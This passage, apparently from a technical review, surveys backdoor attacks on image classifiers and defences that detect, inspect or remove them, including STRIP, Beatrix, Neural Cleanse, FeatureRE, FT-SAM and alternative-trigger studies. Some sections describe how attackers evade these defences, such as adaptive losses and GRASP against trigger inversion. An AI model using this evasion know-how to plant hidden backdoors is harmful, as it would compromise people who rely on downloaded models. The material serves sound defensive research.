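where z is the clean picture. The wave still covers the whole mixture, but at half strength, which may be too weak to activate the backdoor. Blend, for example, almost stopped working when Chen and colleagues halved its strength at test time. An attacker who amplifies the wave at test time makes the attack more reliable but also gives STRIP a stronger signal.

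A warp does not carry over in this way, because the mixture is ½W(x) + ½z, whereas warping the whole mixture would give ½W(x) + ½W(z). The edges in the clean image z stay in place, so the mixture does not follow the warp that the network learned. WaNet's noise mode makes detection harder still, because it trains the network to keep the correct label when an image carries any other warp. The prediction can then change from one mixture to the next, as it does for a clean input.

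Sample-specific triggers cause a similar problem for STRIP, which relies on a trigger still working when it is superimposed on another image. A sample-specific trigger works only on its own image, as Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*. STRIP also failed against the clean-label attack in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, where poisoned and clean inputs had similar entropy on all four datasets.

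### Beatrix: how features occur together

Ma and colleagues designed their detector, Beatrix, for triggers that change from image to image. It checks for unusual relationships between the network's features and does not require every triggered image to have the same pixels or the same average activation.

Suppose two features have activations at four positions. If these are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), the features never occur together. If both are (1, 0, 1, 0), they always do, although the average of each is unchanged. The inner product

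Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢₖ aⱼₖ

distinguishes the two cases, giving 0 in the first and 2 in the second. Here aᵢₖ is the activation of feature i at position k. The Gram matrix contains this number for every pair of features. Beatrix also computes versions in which the activations are first raised to higher powers, which give more weight to strong responses.

The defender uses a small clean set to record the normal range of Gram matrix values for each class. Beatrix then compares each input's Gram matrices with the range for the class that the network predicts, and a large deviation suggests a trigger. A further statistical test identifies the classes the attacker targeted. Ma and colleagues found that about 60% of the features they tested did not follow a bell curve, as earlier methods had assumed they would.

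Beatrix reached an F1 score of 91.1% against sample-specific attacks, including ISSBA and Input-Aware, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. The F1 score combines the share of poisoned images detected with the share of flagged images that are poisoned, so neither figure can be worked out from the score alone.

Guo and colleagues later applied Beatrix to training sets with global triggers, and the results varied widely:

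- On traffic signs with the sine and wrong labels, it detected 87% to 93% of poisoned images and flagged 7% to 9% of clean ones. The poisoned share of the target class ranged from 5% to 55%.
- On digits with the ramp and wrong labels, it detected 42% when 3.5% of the class was poisoned and 87% at 55%. The false-alarm rate was 3% to 4% in both cases.
- On clothing with the very strong ramp and correct labels, it detected between 2.5% and 30% at poisoning rates from 6.9% to 45%. It flagged 5% to 7% of clean images.

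The clothing result is probably due more to the network than to the trigger. That network had 9,216 features in the inspected layer, compared with fewer than 512 for the digits and signs, and Guo and colleagues suggest that inner products become uninformative with so many. Although Beatrix was built for changing triggers, it also had trouble detecting WaNet's warp at low poisoning rates. Over the three CIFAR-10 attacks on which CCA-UD averaged 99.6%, Beatrix detected 67.1% of poisoned images and flagged 7.8% of clean ones.

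### FREAK: which frequencies affect the prediction?

The frequency detector by Zeng and colleagues inspects an image's spectrum, whereas FREAK, from *Don't FREAK Out* (2023), examines how the network responds to that spectrum. FREAK is based on the assumption that a network with a frequency backdoor relies on different frequencies when the trigger is present.

In FREAK, the defender computes the gradient of the network's output with respect to each frequency in the input, which measures how much a small change at that frequency would affect the prediction. The defender then compares the positions of the most sensitive frequencies with those for clean images. The comparison can use the Wasserstein distance, the amount of movement needed to turn one distribution into another. A large distance marks the input as suspicious. The method needs clean test images and access to the network's gradients.

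The paper found a drastic shift in sensitivity for FIBA, FTrojan and the attack by Hammoud and Ghanem. All three place their triggers at chosen frequencies, so they fit the assumption well. SIG should fit it too, since its sine occupies a narrow frequency band. A warp changes different frequencies in different pictures, so there is less reason to expect a consistent shift. The results for these three attacks don't show whether FREAK would detect WaNet or ISSBA.

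### Scale-Up: multiplying the pixel values

Scale-Up multiplies an image's pixel values by several factors, on the assumption that a backdoor prediction is less likely to change than an ordinary one, because brightening a photo of a dog soon destroys the features that identify the dog but leaves the trigger recognisable. The basic version needs only the model's predictions.

Multiplying an image's pixel values can strengthen an added wave in dark areas and erase it in bright ones. Suppose a wave turns two neighbouring pixels of value 100 into 120 and 80. Doubling gives 240 and 160, so the difference between them grows from 40 to 80. Tripling gives 360 and 240, but the 360 is clipped to 255, the maximum pixel value, so the difference shrinks to 15. Brightening leaves a warp's shape in place until clipping removes the edges that reveal it.

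An attacker can also make Scale-Up much less reliable by weakening the trigger at test time, as Lin and colleagues showed.

### TRIM: repairing one region at a time

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, try to remove a trigger from an input as well as detect it. Their method, TRIM, needs no clean data, training data or access to the network's parameters:

1. A segmentation model divides the image into regions.
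2. TRIM skips any region that covers more than a quarter of the image, since it probably contains the main object or the background.
3. It replaces each remaining region in turn with plausible content and asks the classifier for a new prediction.
4. If the prediction changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. It then repairs all the marked regions in the original image.

TRIM also remembers regions that it has already checked, which saves time when similar ones appear later.

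In the main tests, the attacker poisoned 10% of the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, TRIM cut the success rate of BadNets from 97% to 3% and that of an attack labelled "Blended" from 100% to 6%. Clean accuracy under the Blended attack fell from 91% to 88%. On ten ImageNet classes, TRIM cut the success rate of Blended from nearly 100% to 6%, and clean accuracy fell from 83% to 77%.

These figures do not show that TRIM can remove a trigger covering the whole image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy state that the triggers in this comparison measured 3 × 3 pixels, so their Blended trigger appears to be a small translucent patch rather than the full-image blend of Chen and colleagues. Their test of larger triggers went only to 7 × 7 pixels and did not include Blended.

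TRIM's design gives little reason to expect it to work against SIG. Repairing one region removes the wave there but leaves it in at least three quarters of the image, which may be enough to keep the prediction unchanged. For small images, TRIM fills the region by copying information from the surrounding pixels, which also carry the wave under SIG.

Allowing larger repairs can make the defense worse. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy removed the limit on region size, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from about 2% to 8.5%. In another test, against a 24 × 24 patch on larger photographs, raising the share of regions selected for repair from 15% to 50% lowered clean accuracy from 78.5% to 38.2%.

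TRIM was also less effective against Input-Aware triggers, reducing their success rate from 98% to 16% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy attribute the remaining successes to patterns that are hard to isolate in one region and seldom match those TRIM has stored.

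## Can an inspector tell that a trained model has such a backdoor?

A user who downloads a model usually has no training set to search. With only the model and a few clean images, the user must decide whether to trust it before any triggered image arrives. Most inspection methods try to reconstruct the trigger, a technique called trigger inversion.

### How Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger

Getting a model to classify every image as a ship normally takes a large change to each image. But if an attacker has trained the model to label anything with a certain sticker as a ship, adding the sticker is enough. The smallest change that makes the model assign every image to the target class is therefore no larger than the trigger.

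Wang and colleagues, who developed Neural Cleanse, describe a candidate trigger by a pattern p and a mask m. The pattern gives a colour for each pixel, and the mask gives a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far this colour replaces the original:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

For each class t, gradient descent looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

Σ L(f(x′), t) + λ Σ m

The first sum covers the clean images and measures how far the model f is from assigning them to t. The second sum is the total size of the mask. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the candidate trigger sends more than 99% of the images to t.

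The defender then looks for a class whose mask is abnormally small. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance between the mask sizes and their own median. A class with mask size s has the anomaly index

(median − s) / (1.4826 × MAD)

and the defender flags any class with an index above 2. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve.

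Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models whose triggers were white squares, another square patch and a watermark, covering about 1% to 7% of the image. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean models stayed below 2. The recovered trigger was often smaller than the real one. On one face recognition model, the attacker's patch covered 576 pixels but the recovered mask had a size of 171, because the search keeps only what is needed to activate the backdoor.

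An index above 2 originally meant only that a class is more than 95% likely to be an outlier, assuming a bell curve. Clean classes can be outliers too. On a model that recognises 1,283 people, Neural Cleanse flagged the target class and 23 clean ones. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) states that a model above this threshold is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, but the index is weaker evidence than that.

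*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that some recovered triggers worked almost perfectly for classes nobody had poisoned. Even without a backdoor, a single pattern, called a universal adversarial perturbation, can fool a network on many different images. The search can also miss a real trigger, even a patch, by settling on a poor solution that no small adjustment improves.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe Ex-Ray, a method for reducing false alarms. It checks whether a recovered trigger changes the same internal features that naturally distinguish the two classes. If the features largely overlap, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

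Neural Cleanse remains a standard check. For example, *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which studies pretrained image models, runs Neural Cleanse's search for 300 steps per class and adds a penalty that favours smooth masks.

### Why a wave leaves no small mask

Suppose a model sorts 32 × 32 images into ten classes, and the smallest masks for the nine clean classes have sizes 80, 85, 90 and so on up to 120. If the trigger for the tenth class is a 4 × 4 patch, a mask of size 16 is enough. The median of the ten sizes is then 97.5 and the MAD is 12.5, so the target class has an index of about 4.4 and the defender flags it.

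Suppose the trigger is SIG's sine, with a strength of 20 and six cycles. On a mid-grey image, a mask can reproduce the wave by mixing in some white at the crests and some black in the troughs. Raising a pixel from 128 to 148 takes a mask value of about 0.16, and the mask averages about 0.1 over the whole wave. But the image has 1,024 pixels, so the mask's total size is about 101.

That size is ordinary for this model. The target class has an index close to zero, and the class with the smallest mask has an index of only 1.4, so the defender flags nothing. The imitation is also less exact on a real photograph, because the same mask value changes bright and dark pixels by different amounts.

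Wang and colleagues found the same problem when they enlarged a white square on German traffic signs. Once the square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the index fell below 2. The limit depends on the size of the masks for clean classes. Neural Cleanse could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image on the model that recognizes 1,283 people, but only up to 18% on MNIST.

A global trigger does not always escape detection, because the network may respond to something smaller than the full trigger. This happened with WaNet before Nguyen and Tran added the noise mode.

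### Searching beyond the pixels

ABS, the scanner that Liu, Lee and colleagues tested on photo filters, raises the activation of one neuron at a time to find any that push images of different classes toward the same output. It then tries to construct a trigger that excites such a neuron. The trigger can be a patch or a filter-like transformation of the whole image, so ABS does not depend on finding a small mask.

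FeatureRE, which a different group led by Wang and colleagues at Rutgers University developed, searches for a transformation and its internal effect together. It relies on the group's finding that triggered images produce similar values in a few internal features, even when the pixels differ. The method works as follows:

1. The defender splits the model in two at the last convolutional layer. Part A turns an image into features, and part B turns features into a class.
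2. An image-to-image network F plays the role of the trigger. It can change every pixel, but a limit on the mean squared error keeps its output close to the original.
3. A mask m selects a small share of the features, 5% by default. The defender replaces these features in clean images with their average values in the images from F, and checks whether part B now chooses class t.
4. The defender adjusts F and m to make this work more often, while keeping the selected features nearly constant across the images from F.
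5. If the replacement sends more than 80% of images to t, the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor.

In symbols, the search looks for F and m that minimise

L(B((1 − m) · a + m · q), t)

where a is the features of a clean image and q is the average features of the images from F. The mask now covers features instead of pixels, so it can be small even if the trigger changes the whole image.

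The Rutgers group trained 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models for each of four attacks and compared FeatureRE with ABS and three other inversion methods. The defender had ten clean images per class. The table gives the number of backdoored models each method detected out of 20, and the last row gives the number of clean models it flagged out of 20.

| Trigger | ABS | DeepInspect | TABOR | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
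|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Photo filter | 13 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| WaNet | 11 | 11 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Input-Aware | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 19 |
| None (clean models) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

All five methods detected nearly every patch. ABS did better than the other older methods on photo filters, as its design would suggest, but it missed most Input-Aware models. Except for FeatureRE's, these results fit the conclusion of Abbasi and colleagues that reverse-engineering tools work on reusable patches but struggle with triggers that depend on the input.

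In smaller tests, FeatureRE detected all ten models with a SIG backdoor and flagged one of ten clean models. It also detected four of five ISSBA models trained on ImageNet and flagged none of the five clean models. The ISSBA test is too small to give a reliable detection rate.

FeatureRE also did better than two methods that learn from examples of clean and backdoored models. It detected 17 of 20 WaNet models, while ULP, one of the two methods, detected 1.

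An attacker who knows about FeatureRE can weaken it. The Rutgers group added a term to the training loss that mixes the backdoor's features with ordinary ones, and FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. A detector that labeled every model clean would score 50% on an evenly split test. The added term also reduced the model's clean accuracy from 94% to 87% and the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 94%.

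UNICORN widens the search by letting the defender's program choose the space in which the trigger is small. It learns a transformation φ of the image along with the mask and pattern:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · p)

If φ leaves the image unchanged, UNICORN looks for the same kind of trigger as Neural Cleanse. If φ converts the image into frequencies, the mask selects frequencies instead of pixels. SIG's sine covers every pixel but only a few frequencies, so a small frequency mask might be enough to capture it. UNICORN also requires the trigger's effect to be separable from ordinary features in the model's intermediate layers.

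Reese and colleagues report that the triggers UNICORN recovered had an average attack success rate of 95.6% across eight kinds of attack. This figure measures how well the recovered triggers work on backdoored models, so it is not comparable with FeatureRE's detection rates, which measure how often the method distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones. A search can also recover an effective trigger for a clean class, as *Pick your Poison* found with Neural Cleanse.

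BTI-DBF first identifies the features that the model needs to classify clean images correctly. It then looks for a change to the image that disturbs the other features and leaves the needed ones alone. The defender therefore does not have to guess whether the trigger is a patch, a wave or a warp. But the method assumes that the model keeps the two kinds of feature reasonably separate, the same assumption that the adaptive attack on FeatureRE exploited.

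Attackers can also interfere with the search for the trigger. All these methods follow gradients, so they work only if changes in the model's output lead toward the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, which modifies existing attacks to alter how the model responds near triggered images. This lets the attacks evade gradient-based inversion without making the backdoor less effective.

### Detection without reconstructing the trigger

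MM-BD avoids the question of what the trigger looks like. It considers only the scores that the model gives to each class. The margin of class t on an input x is its score minus the highest score of any other class:

g_t(x) − max g_k(x), for k ≠ t

For each class, the program starts from random inputs and changes them to make this margin as large as possible. It then tests whether the largest of these margins is improbably large compared with the others. The defender needs no clean images.

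The method relies on a side effect of training in a dirty-label attack, where the model sees the trigger on images of many classes, always with the target label. To reduce its loss, the model has to raise the target class's score enough to override the other features in each image. An input without those competing features can then raise the target's score unusually far above the other classes' scores.

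This reasoning applies equally to patch, wave and warp triggers, because the search need not reproduce the attacker's trigger. It is less convincing for a clean-label attack with very few poisoned images, where the trigger appears only on images that already support the target label. An attacker who controls training could also penalize large margins. A clean class with unusually distinctive features might have a large margin too, so an outlier does not prove poisoning.

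### Photo filters in the TrojAI tests

In the TrojAI programme, research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models that the teams had not seen. The main image triggers were polygons and photo filters. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a polygon trigger as a single-colour shape placed at one location.

Reese and colleagues write that filters challenge inversion methods' common assumption that a trigger sits in one compact area. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), which looked for unusual final-layer weights in 174 backdoored and 502 clean TrojAI models, also calls a filter a more complicated attack than a local patch.

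But filters were easier to detect in the September 2022 round. Reese and colleagues analysed the results of 96 successful detectors from six teams on 216 models. Detection accuracy was more than 20% lower on backdoored models without photo-filter triggers. Polygons and filters covering only part of the image were harder to detect than filters covering the whole image. Reese and colleagues suggest that a subtle local change may avoid detection better than a change to the whole image.

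This seems to contradict the Rutgers results, in which K-Arm missed every filter model. One difference is that the TrojAI teams had example models to develop and tune their detectors on, and many examined a model's weights instead of searching for a patch. Someone who has seen many filter backdoors can look for the traces they leave, whereas K-Arm in the Rutgers test had to find a kind of trigger it was not designed for.

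The TrojAI result also concerns strong filters. Cheng and colleagues found that such filters cause many errors even in clean networks. A model must change a great deal to assign the filtered images reliably to one class, which could make the backdoor easier to detect from its weights. A WaNet warp or a faint wave alters the image far less, so the TrojAI result does not show that every global trigger is easy to detect.

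Reese and colleagues estimated the effect of each model property by training decision trees to imitate only detectors that had already performed well, with an average AUC of 0.92. The size of the filter advantage may therefore differ for weaker detectors.

Over the whole programme, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew larger. Weight analysis was much faster and worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison. Accuracy also depended on the type of network. In the September 2022 round, one team's detectors were right on 95% of ResNet-50 models but only 77% of vision transformers.

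### What a backdoor looks like inside a vision transformer

A vision transformer divides an image into squares and represents each one as a list of numbers, called a token. A series of layers processes the tokens and passes information between them. An extra summary token collects information from the rest, and the model uses this token to choose the class.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, examined where these models represent a trigger. They used backdoored transformers from BackdoorBench, all with dirty-label attacks. For each layer, they averaged the difference between the activations h of an image with and without the trigger:

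r = average of [h(triggered image) − h(clean image)]

The result is a direction in the space of activations. To test whether it causes the backdoor behaviour, they added it to the activations of clean images. Averaged over 33 models, this sent 93.7% of the images to the target class when they applied it to every token. They also changed the weights W so that the layers could no longer write anything in that direction:

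W_new = W − r rᵀW

where r has length one. The attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Blend on CIFAR-100 was the one attack that often survived, with a success rate of 54% in one model. For most of the attacks, a single direction therefore controls much of the backdoor, even when the trigger's pixels differ between images.

How the model reaches that direction depends on the trigger. BadNets uses the same patch in the same place, and Blend uses a fixed picture whose parts fall on different tokens. With both triggers, each position always contains the same part of the pattern, so adding the all-token direction worked from the earliest layers. The summary token picked up the trigger only later, after the model had combined information from different positions.

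WaNet, ISSBA and BppAttack change each image differently, and adding a fixed direction to all tokens in the first layers did not fully reproduce these attacks. But the summary token represented the trigger earlier than it did for fixed patterns. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this to the small disturbances that these triggers leave all over the image. The model can detect such a disturbance in each token separately, without needing to know its position.

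The same internal direction can also make a backdoor vulnerable to an ordinary adversarial search. Karayalçin and colleagues changed clean images by up to 8 levels per pixel value to make the models misclassify them, without specifying a class for the search to target. A CIFAR-100 model with a BppAttack backdoor assigned 41% of the altered images to the backdoor's target class, one of 100 classes. For Blend, the share was 0.2%.

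The WaNet result was much weaker, at 4%, and similar numbers of images moved to other classes. But when a WaNet or BppAttack model classified an altered image as the target class, the image's activations in the middle layers had usually moved along the backdoor direction. Patch models did not show this pattern. A search limited to faint changes can imitate a faint trigger much more easily than a bright patch.

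An inspector who doesn't know the trigger cannot compute the backdoor direction and needs another way to look for it. One possibility is to use feature-space inversion methods such as UNICORN and BTI-DBF, but Karayalçin and colleagues point out that these generally look for a set of backdoor neurons. This search is less well founded in a transformer, where one feature can be spread over many neurons.

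They instead propose a check that uses only the weights. For each class, the model's final layer has a list of weights, c, that determines which activations raise that class's score. The inspector computes cᵀW for the early layers and adds up the absolute values above a chosen threshold. A large total means that early layers can affect that class's score almost directly, a shortcut that a backdoor might create. The inspector flags the class with the highest total if it exceeds the second highest by more than three standard deviations of the remaining totals.

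The check takes about a minute per model and needs no images. It easily detected WaNet and BppAttack, but ISSBA was often borderline. It failed on patch triggers such as TrojanNN, so its strengths are almost the reverse of Neural Cleanse's. The result depends on the threshold and the number of layers, although WaNet stood out under many combinations. Karayalçin and colleagues expect that an attacker with full control over training, which WaNet and BppAttack already require, could evade the check fairly easily.

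## Can the backdoor be prevented during training or removed afterwards?

A user who suspects a backdoor can discard the model, but training another is expensive, and training on the same poisoned data would implant the backdoor again. Defenders have therefore developed ways to train a clean model on poisoned data and to repair a model that already has a backdoor. Clean accuracy matters as much as ASR when evaluating these defences, because a defence can lower ASR by ruining the model.

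### Anti-Backdoor Learning

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the training loss. In every case, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data, but for SIG it fell more slowly.

A network evidently learns a single trigger sooner than it learns all the ways a ship can look. The method, ABL, uses this difference to find poisoned images during training. The defender must control training but needs no clean data:

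1. For the first 20 passes, the defender trains on all the images with the modified loss sign(L − γ) · L, where L is an image's ordinary loss and γ is 0.5. Training lowers L while it is above 0.5 and pushes it back up once it is below. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the label a probability of about 61%. Clean images stay near this level, but the network learns poisoned images so quickly that their loss drops below it anyway.
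2. The defender sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. The defender trains normally on the whole dataset for 60 more passes to restore accuracy.
4. For the last 20 passes, the defender minimises the average loss on the other images minus the average loss on the set-aside ones. The network becomes worse at predicting the set-aside labels, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class.

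In a test with BadNets on CIFAR-10, 100% of the set-aside images were poisoned when the modified loss was used, compared with 26% without it. The unlearning step is necessary because setting aside 1% of the dataset leaves most of the poisoned images in it. When Li and colleagues discarded the set-aside images and retrained from scratch, BadNets still succeeded on 100% of triggered images, compared with 3% with unlearning.

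The table gives their results for SIG and Input-Aware triggers. For Input-Aware, they poisoned the dataset using an already trained trigger generator, so the attacker did not control the victim's training.

| Attack and dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG, CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 0.1% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
| SIG, traffic signs | 97.1% | 5.1% | 97.1% | 96.3% |
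| SIG, 12 ImageNet classes | 98.6% | 0.2% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Input-Aware, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 18.5% | 83.9% | 85.3% |
| Input-Aware, traffic signs | 100% | 6.2% | 97.3% | 95.8% |

ABL also cut SIG's success rate from 62% to 0.01% when only 1% of CIFAR-10 carried the wave. Blend was harder to remove and kept a success rate of 16% to 25% on the three datasets. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend and SIG are harder to isolate than other triggers because clean photographs can contain similar patterns.

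### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning

Repair methods start from a finished model and a small set of clean images, often 5% of the size of the training set. The simplest is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little longer on the clean images. Fine-pruning first removes neurons that the backdoor may be using:

1. The defender runs clean images through the model and records how active each neuron is, usually in the last convolutional layer.
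2. The defender removes the least active neurons, on the assumption that the backdoor uses neurons that ordinary images leave idle, and stops when clean accuracy has fallen too far.
3. The defender fine-tunes the remaining network to recover the lost accuracy.

Fine-pruning assumes that the neurons that respond to the trigger don't also respond to ordinary images. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) found that fine-pruning cut SIG's success rate on CIFAR-10 only from 99.9% to 74.3%. They suspect that the last convolutional layer of their network had too few neurons for separate ones to handle the trigger and ordinary images. Fine-tuning alone cut the success rate to 9.2%.

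Fine-pruning did better on a larger network, but mainly because of the fine-tuning. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023; not the group that developed BAAT) tested the pruning and fine-tuning stages on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. After pruning alone, SIG still succeeded on 79% of images, and WaNet and Input-Aware on more than 99%. Fine-tuning then reduced the rates to 7% for SIG, 0.7% for WaNet and 11% for Input-Aware.

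### Neural Attention Distillation

Neural Attention Distillation, or NAD, uses a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model to guide the repair of the original:

1. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on the clean images. This copy is the teacher, and the original model is the student.
2. At several layers, the defender computes an attention map for each network. The map adds up the squared activations of all the channels at each position, A(F) = Σ |Fᵢ|², and so shows which parts of the image the layer responds to most.
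3. The defender fine-tunes the student on the same clean images, with an added penalty for differences between its attention maps and the teacher's.

With each map scaled to length one, the student's loss is

L + β Σ ‖A(F_T)/‖A(F_T)‖ − A(F_S)/‖A(F_S)‖‖

where L is the ordinary classification loss, T is the teacher, S is the student and the sum covers the chosen layers. The constant β sets how closely the student must follow the teacher.

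Li and colleagues report that NAD lowered SIG's success rate from 99.9% to 2.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.4% to 82.0%. For Refool's reflection attack on traffic signs, success fell from 95.2% to 3.2% and accuracy from 82.4% to 80.7%. However, they chose a different β for each attack. A defender who does not know which attack to expect could not tune β this way, so NAD may work less well in practice.

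### FT-SAM: fine-tuning with larger steps

Fine-tuning often fails to remove a backdoor because the model already classifies clean images well, so its loss on them is low and its weights barely change. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a Blend backdoor for 100 passes, and the attack's success rate fell only from 98% to 82%. They also found that the neurons most affected by a trigger tend to have large weights.

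Their method, FT-SAM, uses sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique that looks for weights whose surroundings also have a low loss. It solves

min over w, max over ε: L(w + ε), subject to ‖T⁻¹ε‖₂ ≤ ρ

where w stands for the weights, ε is a temporary change to them and L is the loss on clean images. T is a diagonal matrix containing the absolute value of each weight, and ρ limits the size of the change. Each training step has three parts:

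1. The defender computes the gradient g of the loss on a batch of clean images.
2. The defender temporarily moves the weights by ε = ρT²g / ‖Tg‖₂, which raises the loss as much as possible within the limit, to a first approximation.
3. The defender computes the gradient at the moved weights and uses it to update the original ones.

Because of T, large weights move much further than small ones. With the same gradient, a weight four times as large moves 16 times as far. The disturbed model makes more errors, so corrections are larger than in plain fine-tuning, particularly for neurons with large weights.

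Zhu and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 using BackdoorBench's default attack settings at the time, with 10% of the training set poisoned. Each entry gives the ASR, then the clean accuracy.

| Defence | SIG | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% / 84.5% | 98.9% / 92.8% | 98.4% / 94.0% |
| ABL | 0.0% / 48.1% | 93.0% / 67.2% | 98.8% / 50.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 5.7% / 90.5% | 1.3% / 93.1% | 65.9% / 93.0% |
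| Fine-pruning | 7.1% / 90.8% | 0.7% / 92.9% | 11.0% / 94.1% |
| NAD | 6.6% / 90.1% | 0.7% / 93.1% | 10.4% / 94.1% |
| FT-SAM | 0.8% / 91.2% | 1.0% / 92.9% | 1.1% / 93.8% |

FT-SAM was the only method that nearly eliminated all three backdoors without a significant loss of accuracy. Even with clean images equal to 1% of the training set, it cut SIG's success rate to 1.0%, at an accuracy of 88.3%. But plain fine-tuning was enough for WaNet and nearly enough for SIG, so these two attacks are a weak test of which repair method is best.

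Fine-tuning also trained the SIG model on unaltered images of the target class for the first time, since the attack had altered every image of that class in the original training set. This probably explains why accuracy rose by about six points.

The ABL results differ greatly from those in its original paper. For SIG, one possible cause is that the set-aside images have correct labels, so unlearning them trains the network to give wrong answers. This cannot explain the whole drop in accuracy, since failing on every image of one CIFAR-10 class would lower it by only ten points. ABL also lowered accuracy under every other attack Zhu and colleagues tested, which suggests that its settings did not suit their network, a different and larger one than Li and colleagues had used.

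### Reconstructing the trigger's effect inside the model

A defender who had triggered images could measure how much the trigger changes each neuron's activation, then retrain the model to ignore those changes. A neuron's trigger-activated change is its activation on a triggered image minus its activation on the original, averaged over many images. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) estimates these changes from clean images alone.

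They work with the features h that the model's final layer uses to choose a class. For each class k, they find the smallest vector s that makes the model assign every clean image to k when they add s to its features:

minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j)ᵀ(hᵢ + s) + b_k − b_j ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

Here w_k and b_k are the final layer's weights and constant for class k. (Iwahana and colleagues leave out the constants when they state the problem.) As in Neural Cleanse, the target class should need an unusually small change, which here means a short vector. But this method searches over features instead of pixels, so a trigger that covers the whole image causes no special difficulty. The problem is also convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor solution.

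The defender converts the ten vector lengths for CIFAR-10 into standard scores, which measure how many standard deviations each lies from the average, and identifies a class as the target if its score is below −2. In tests with six attacks, the target class scored between −2.35 and −2.92, while the lowest score in a clean model was −1.48. With ten classes, no score can fall below −3, so the target-class scores are strong outliers.

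The method also identified the target class in every model tested on traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet. The threshold for Tiny-ImageNet was −3.5, though, because a class in the clean model scored −2.45. A defender would need clean models to choose such a threshold.

To remove the backdoor, the defender adds the target class's vector to the features of clean images and fine-tunes the model to still predict their correct labels. The loss also includes a term for unaltered clean images to preserve accuracy. The table again lists ASR first and clean accuracy second.

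| Attack and dataset | No defence | Fine-pruning | FT-SAM | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend, CIFAR-10 | 99.9% / 93.3% | 14.0% / 93.1% | 4.5% / 92.7% | 1.7% / 91.8% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.6% / 93.4% | 0.8% / 93.4% | 1.3% / 92.6% | 0.5% / 92.4% |
| Input-Aware, CIFAR-10 | 98.8% / 93.6% | 0.3% / 93.4% | 1.0% / 93.0% | 0.4% / 92.4% |
| Blend, traffic signs | 99.5% / 93.9% | 97.8% / 94.7% | 60.8% / 94.6% | 7.1% / 93.4% |
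| WaNet, traffic signs | 97.1% / 94.0% | 10.8% / 95.8% | 0.0% / 95.4% | 0.0% / 95.6% |
| Input-Aware, traffic signs | 97.2% / 94.1% | 75.6% / 94.3% | 0.2% / 94.5% | 0.0% / 94.2% |

The new method's main advantage over FT-SAM was against Blend, because FT-SAM left most of the Blend backdoor in the traffic-sign model. FT-SAM removed the warp and sample-specific backdoors about as well as the new method did, so a trigger that evades detection is not necessarily hard to remove. Iwahana and colleagues did not test SIG or any other clean-label attack, and they poisoned 10% of the training set throughout.

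### Does removing the trigger remove the backdoor?

All these evaluations count a repair as successful if the original trigger stops working. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that this is not enough:

1. Poisoned training creates a region of the network's feature space that leads to the target class, and the trigger moves images into it.
2. The network reduces each image to a much shorter list of features, so many different pixel changes can have a similar effect on those features.
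3. Some of these other changes should also move images into the region. Abad and colleagues call them alternative triggers.
4. A defence may teach the model to ignore the original trigger but leave the region in place, so alternative triggers still work.

To find alternative triggers, they first compute a backdoor direction d from average features, much as Karayalçin and colleagues did for vision transformers. They then alter each image x step by step to increase

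J(x) = −L(f(x), t) + β φ(x) · d

where φ(x) is the image's features. The first term favours the target class t, and the second favours movement along the backdoor direction. In the main tests, no pixel value could change by more than 32 levels.

They applied this search to CIFAR-10 models that had been repaired with either NAD or BAN. BAN fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons. The table gives the success rates.

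| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| Blend | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
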